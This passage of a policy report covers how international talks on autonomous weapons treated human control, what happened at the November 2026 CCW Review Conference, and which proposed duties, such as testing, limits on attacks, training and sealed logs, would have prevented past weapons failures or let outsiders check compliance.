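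The final wording on human control is also open to narrow readings. Shortly before the group adopted the text, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The UN transcript records no objection before the chair suspended the meeting. An unsupervised tower gun could fit Türkiye's reading if a commander had authorised its mission beforehand.

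### What states wanted from the text

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to a treaty, according to Reuters, and the United States sought more flexibility on human judgement. In United Nations preparations for the Review Conference, Russia repeated its view that states need no new restrictions and should each decide what form human control takes. It hoped the expert group would continue as a forum for discussion.

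Korea was easier to satisfy. On 3 September it told the United Nations meeting that the group was not "almost there" but "actually there", and that it was generally ready to accept the chair's text as it stood. It would have preferred some points handled differently but did not name them, and it urged other governments to propose only critical changes. The chair's text still contained the safeguards on reliability, so it was closer to Korea's 2015 warning about malfunction than the version the group adopted. But Korea did not mention malfunction in its statement, so its support may have had more to do with reaching consensus.

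Switzerland and Austria called the same text a minimum, and Switzerland and Brazil warned against weakening it further. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. It feared a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which might follow if every government decides for itself what control means.

Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft a strong basis for a treaty but also asked for two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, so that a drone could not attack a farmhouse merely because soldiers were using it. The first rule would ban the tower gun, however alert its supervisor was. The second would let the drone over the valley attack tanks, but not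 every vehicle on the northern road.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a mandate to finish those negotiations within one year.

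Support for a treaty had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By early September there were 76, including 70 of the 128 parties, or about 55 per cent. The campaign counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. In October, according to Anews, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly. That figure is larger partly because a government can vote for a resolution without promising to accept a treaty on a particular timetable.

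Under the consensus rule, a majority wasn't enough. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites a Guardian report that Russia had obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks. The LB.ua article also lists Ukraine, which uses many of these technologies in combat, among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028, according to Anews, the group is to advise governments on whether to make the result a binding CCW protocol. Until then, the agreement creates no new restrictions, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

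This is more than Russia's forum for discussion, since the group now has to produce something by a set date. It is much less than the treaty supporters wanted. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to start negotiations immediately. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

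If the expert group deadlocks again, supporters of a treaty could turn to the General Assembly, where most decisions don't need consensus. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots suggested this before the conference. A treaty from the Assembly could be stronger, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and the governments that opposed a negotiating mandate in Geneva probably wouldn't join.

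### Which duties would have changed the outcome

The table compares the duties in the directive and the December draft with the failures described earlier. It is based on the assumption that an army carries out each duty, which it may not.

| Duty | Failure it could have prevented or reduced | Failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests | The unexpected number of M85 duds, if trials had used older bomblets and stronger charges | The shooting of the villagers, if no tester had thought of people fleeing a fire |
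| New tests after a change | The reversed sign, if an update introduced it | The Patriot's overly broad description of an anti-radiation missile, which was not a new error |
| Limit on running time | The Patriot's timing error at Dhahran | The reversed sign, which does harm from the first minute |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Most of the wrong attacks by the fifty tower guns | Any first wrong attack, including both Patriot shootdowns |
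| Ability to deactivate | The later bursts from a gun with a stuck relay | The first burst from a gun that fires after half a second |
| Training in the weapon's limitations | The loss of the Tornado | A flaw that nobody has found yet |

Diplomats give little attention to the duty to train people, but it is one of the rules more likely to have saved lives. The December draft asked states to teach personnel what a weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do. If the Patriot crew had known that a descending aircraft could look like an anti-radiation missile, they might have waited long enough to save the Tornado, though they might still have fired.

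"Human judgement" is harder to assess, because people were exercising it in most of the accidents. The captain of the Gettysburg decided to fire, as did the crew of the Vincennes. A court might find that they judged badly, but they were clearly involved in the decisions. Requiring human judgement helps only if other rules give the person deciding time, training and information that doesn't come from the same faulty computer.

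Most of these duties also would not have prevented the first mistake in every case. The limits mainly reduce deaths after something has gone wrong, whereas tests and training can sometimes prevent the mistake. Adopting only one kind of duty would be a poor choice for an army, although a limit on attacks costs much less than three thousand trials.

### What outsiders can check

In the United States, Pentagon officials approve the department's own weapons. The department publishes the directive, but outsiders seldom see the reviews or test results for a particular weapon. The independent test office, which is supposed to act as a check on the armed forces, lost about half of its civilian posts between May 2025 and January 2026. Senator Gallego was able to send a letter with six questions, but villagers living near one of these guns have no way to find out whether it passed its tests.

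The Geneva text doesn't fill this gap. The December draft called for each state to investigate and report incidents through its own internal mechanisms. It encouraged states to voluntarily exchange practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one of the last paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Türkiye said it understood that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

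Even with access to a base, inspectors would find some duties much easier to check than others. Suppose an army has 200 tower guns and must fit each with a steel block that stops the barrel from turning towards the base. If 10 guns lack the block, inspectors who visit 20 towers at random have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If 10 guns instead lack a supervisor, the inspectors are less likely to find out, because soldiers can sit down at the screens when the inspectors arrive at the gate.

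Software settings are even easier to change. A gun set to wait ten seconds during an inspection may be reset to half a second the next morning, and it will look the same. The draft's limits on duration, area and number of attacks could all be settings of this kind. An army also has good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy who knew that the gun stopped after two attacks could send more people than it would fire on.

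Outsiders can sometimes check a weapon's results instead of its design. King and colleagues could do this for the M85 because the duds were still on the ground. An unintended engagement leaves much less evidence. A burned-out tractor doesn't show whether a classifier mistook it for a tank or an officer chose to attack it, and nobody outside the army knows how many other tractors the drone flew past.

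It could help if each gun kept a sealed log of its software version, its limits, who authorised it, when it fired and when someone pressed the stop button. Engineers can make later changes to the log detectable, but this wouldn't stop an army from entering false information in the first place. After a disputed shooting, the army could show the log to an investigator without publishing the gun's settings. The Geneva text's new mandate could include a duty to keep such logs, but a state with something to hide could still refuse to hand them over.

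The log would also need to show more than who was on duty, because a soldier can be logged in but asleep. If the army staged occasional faults to keep its supervisors alert, the log could record how many each of them caught. An investigator who learned that the soldier on duty had stopped 3 of the last 20 staged faults would have good evidence about whether anyone had been supervising the gun.
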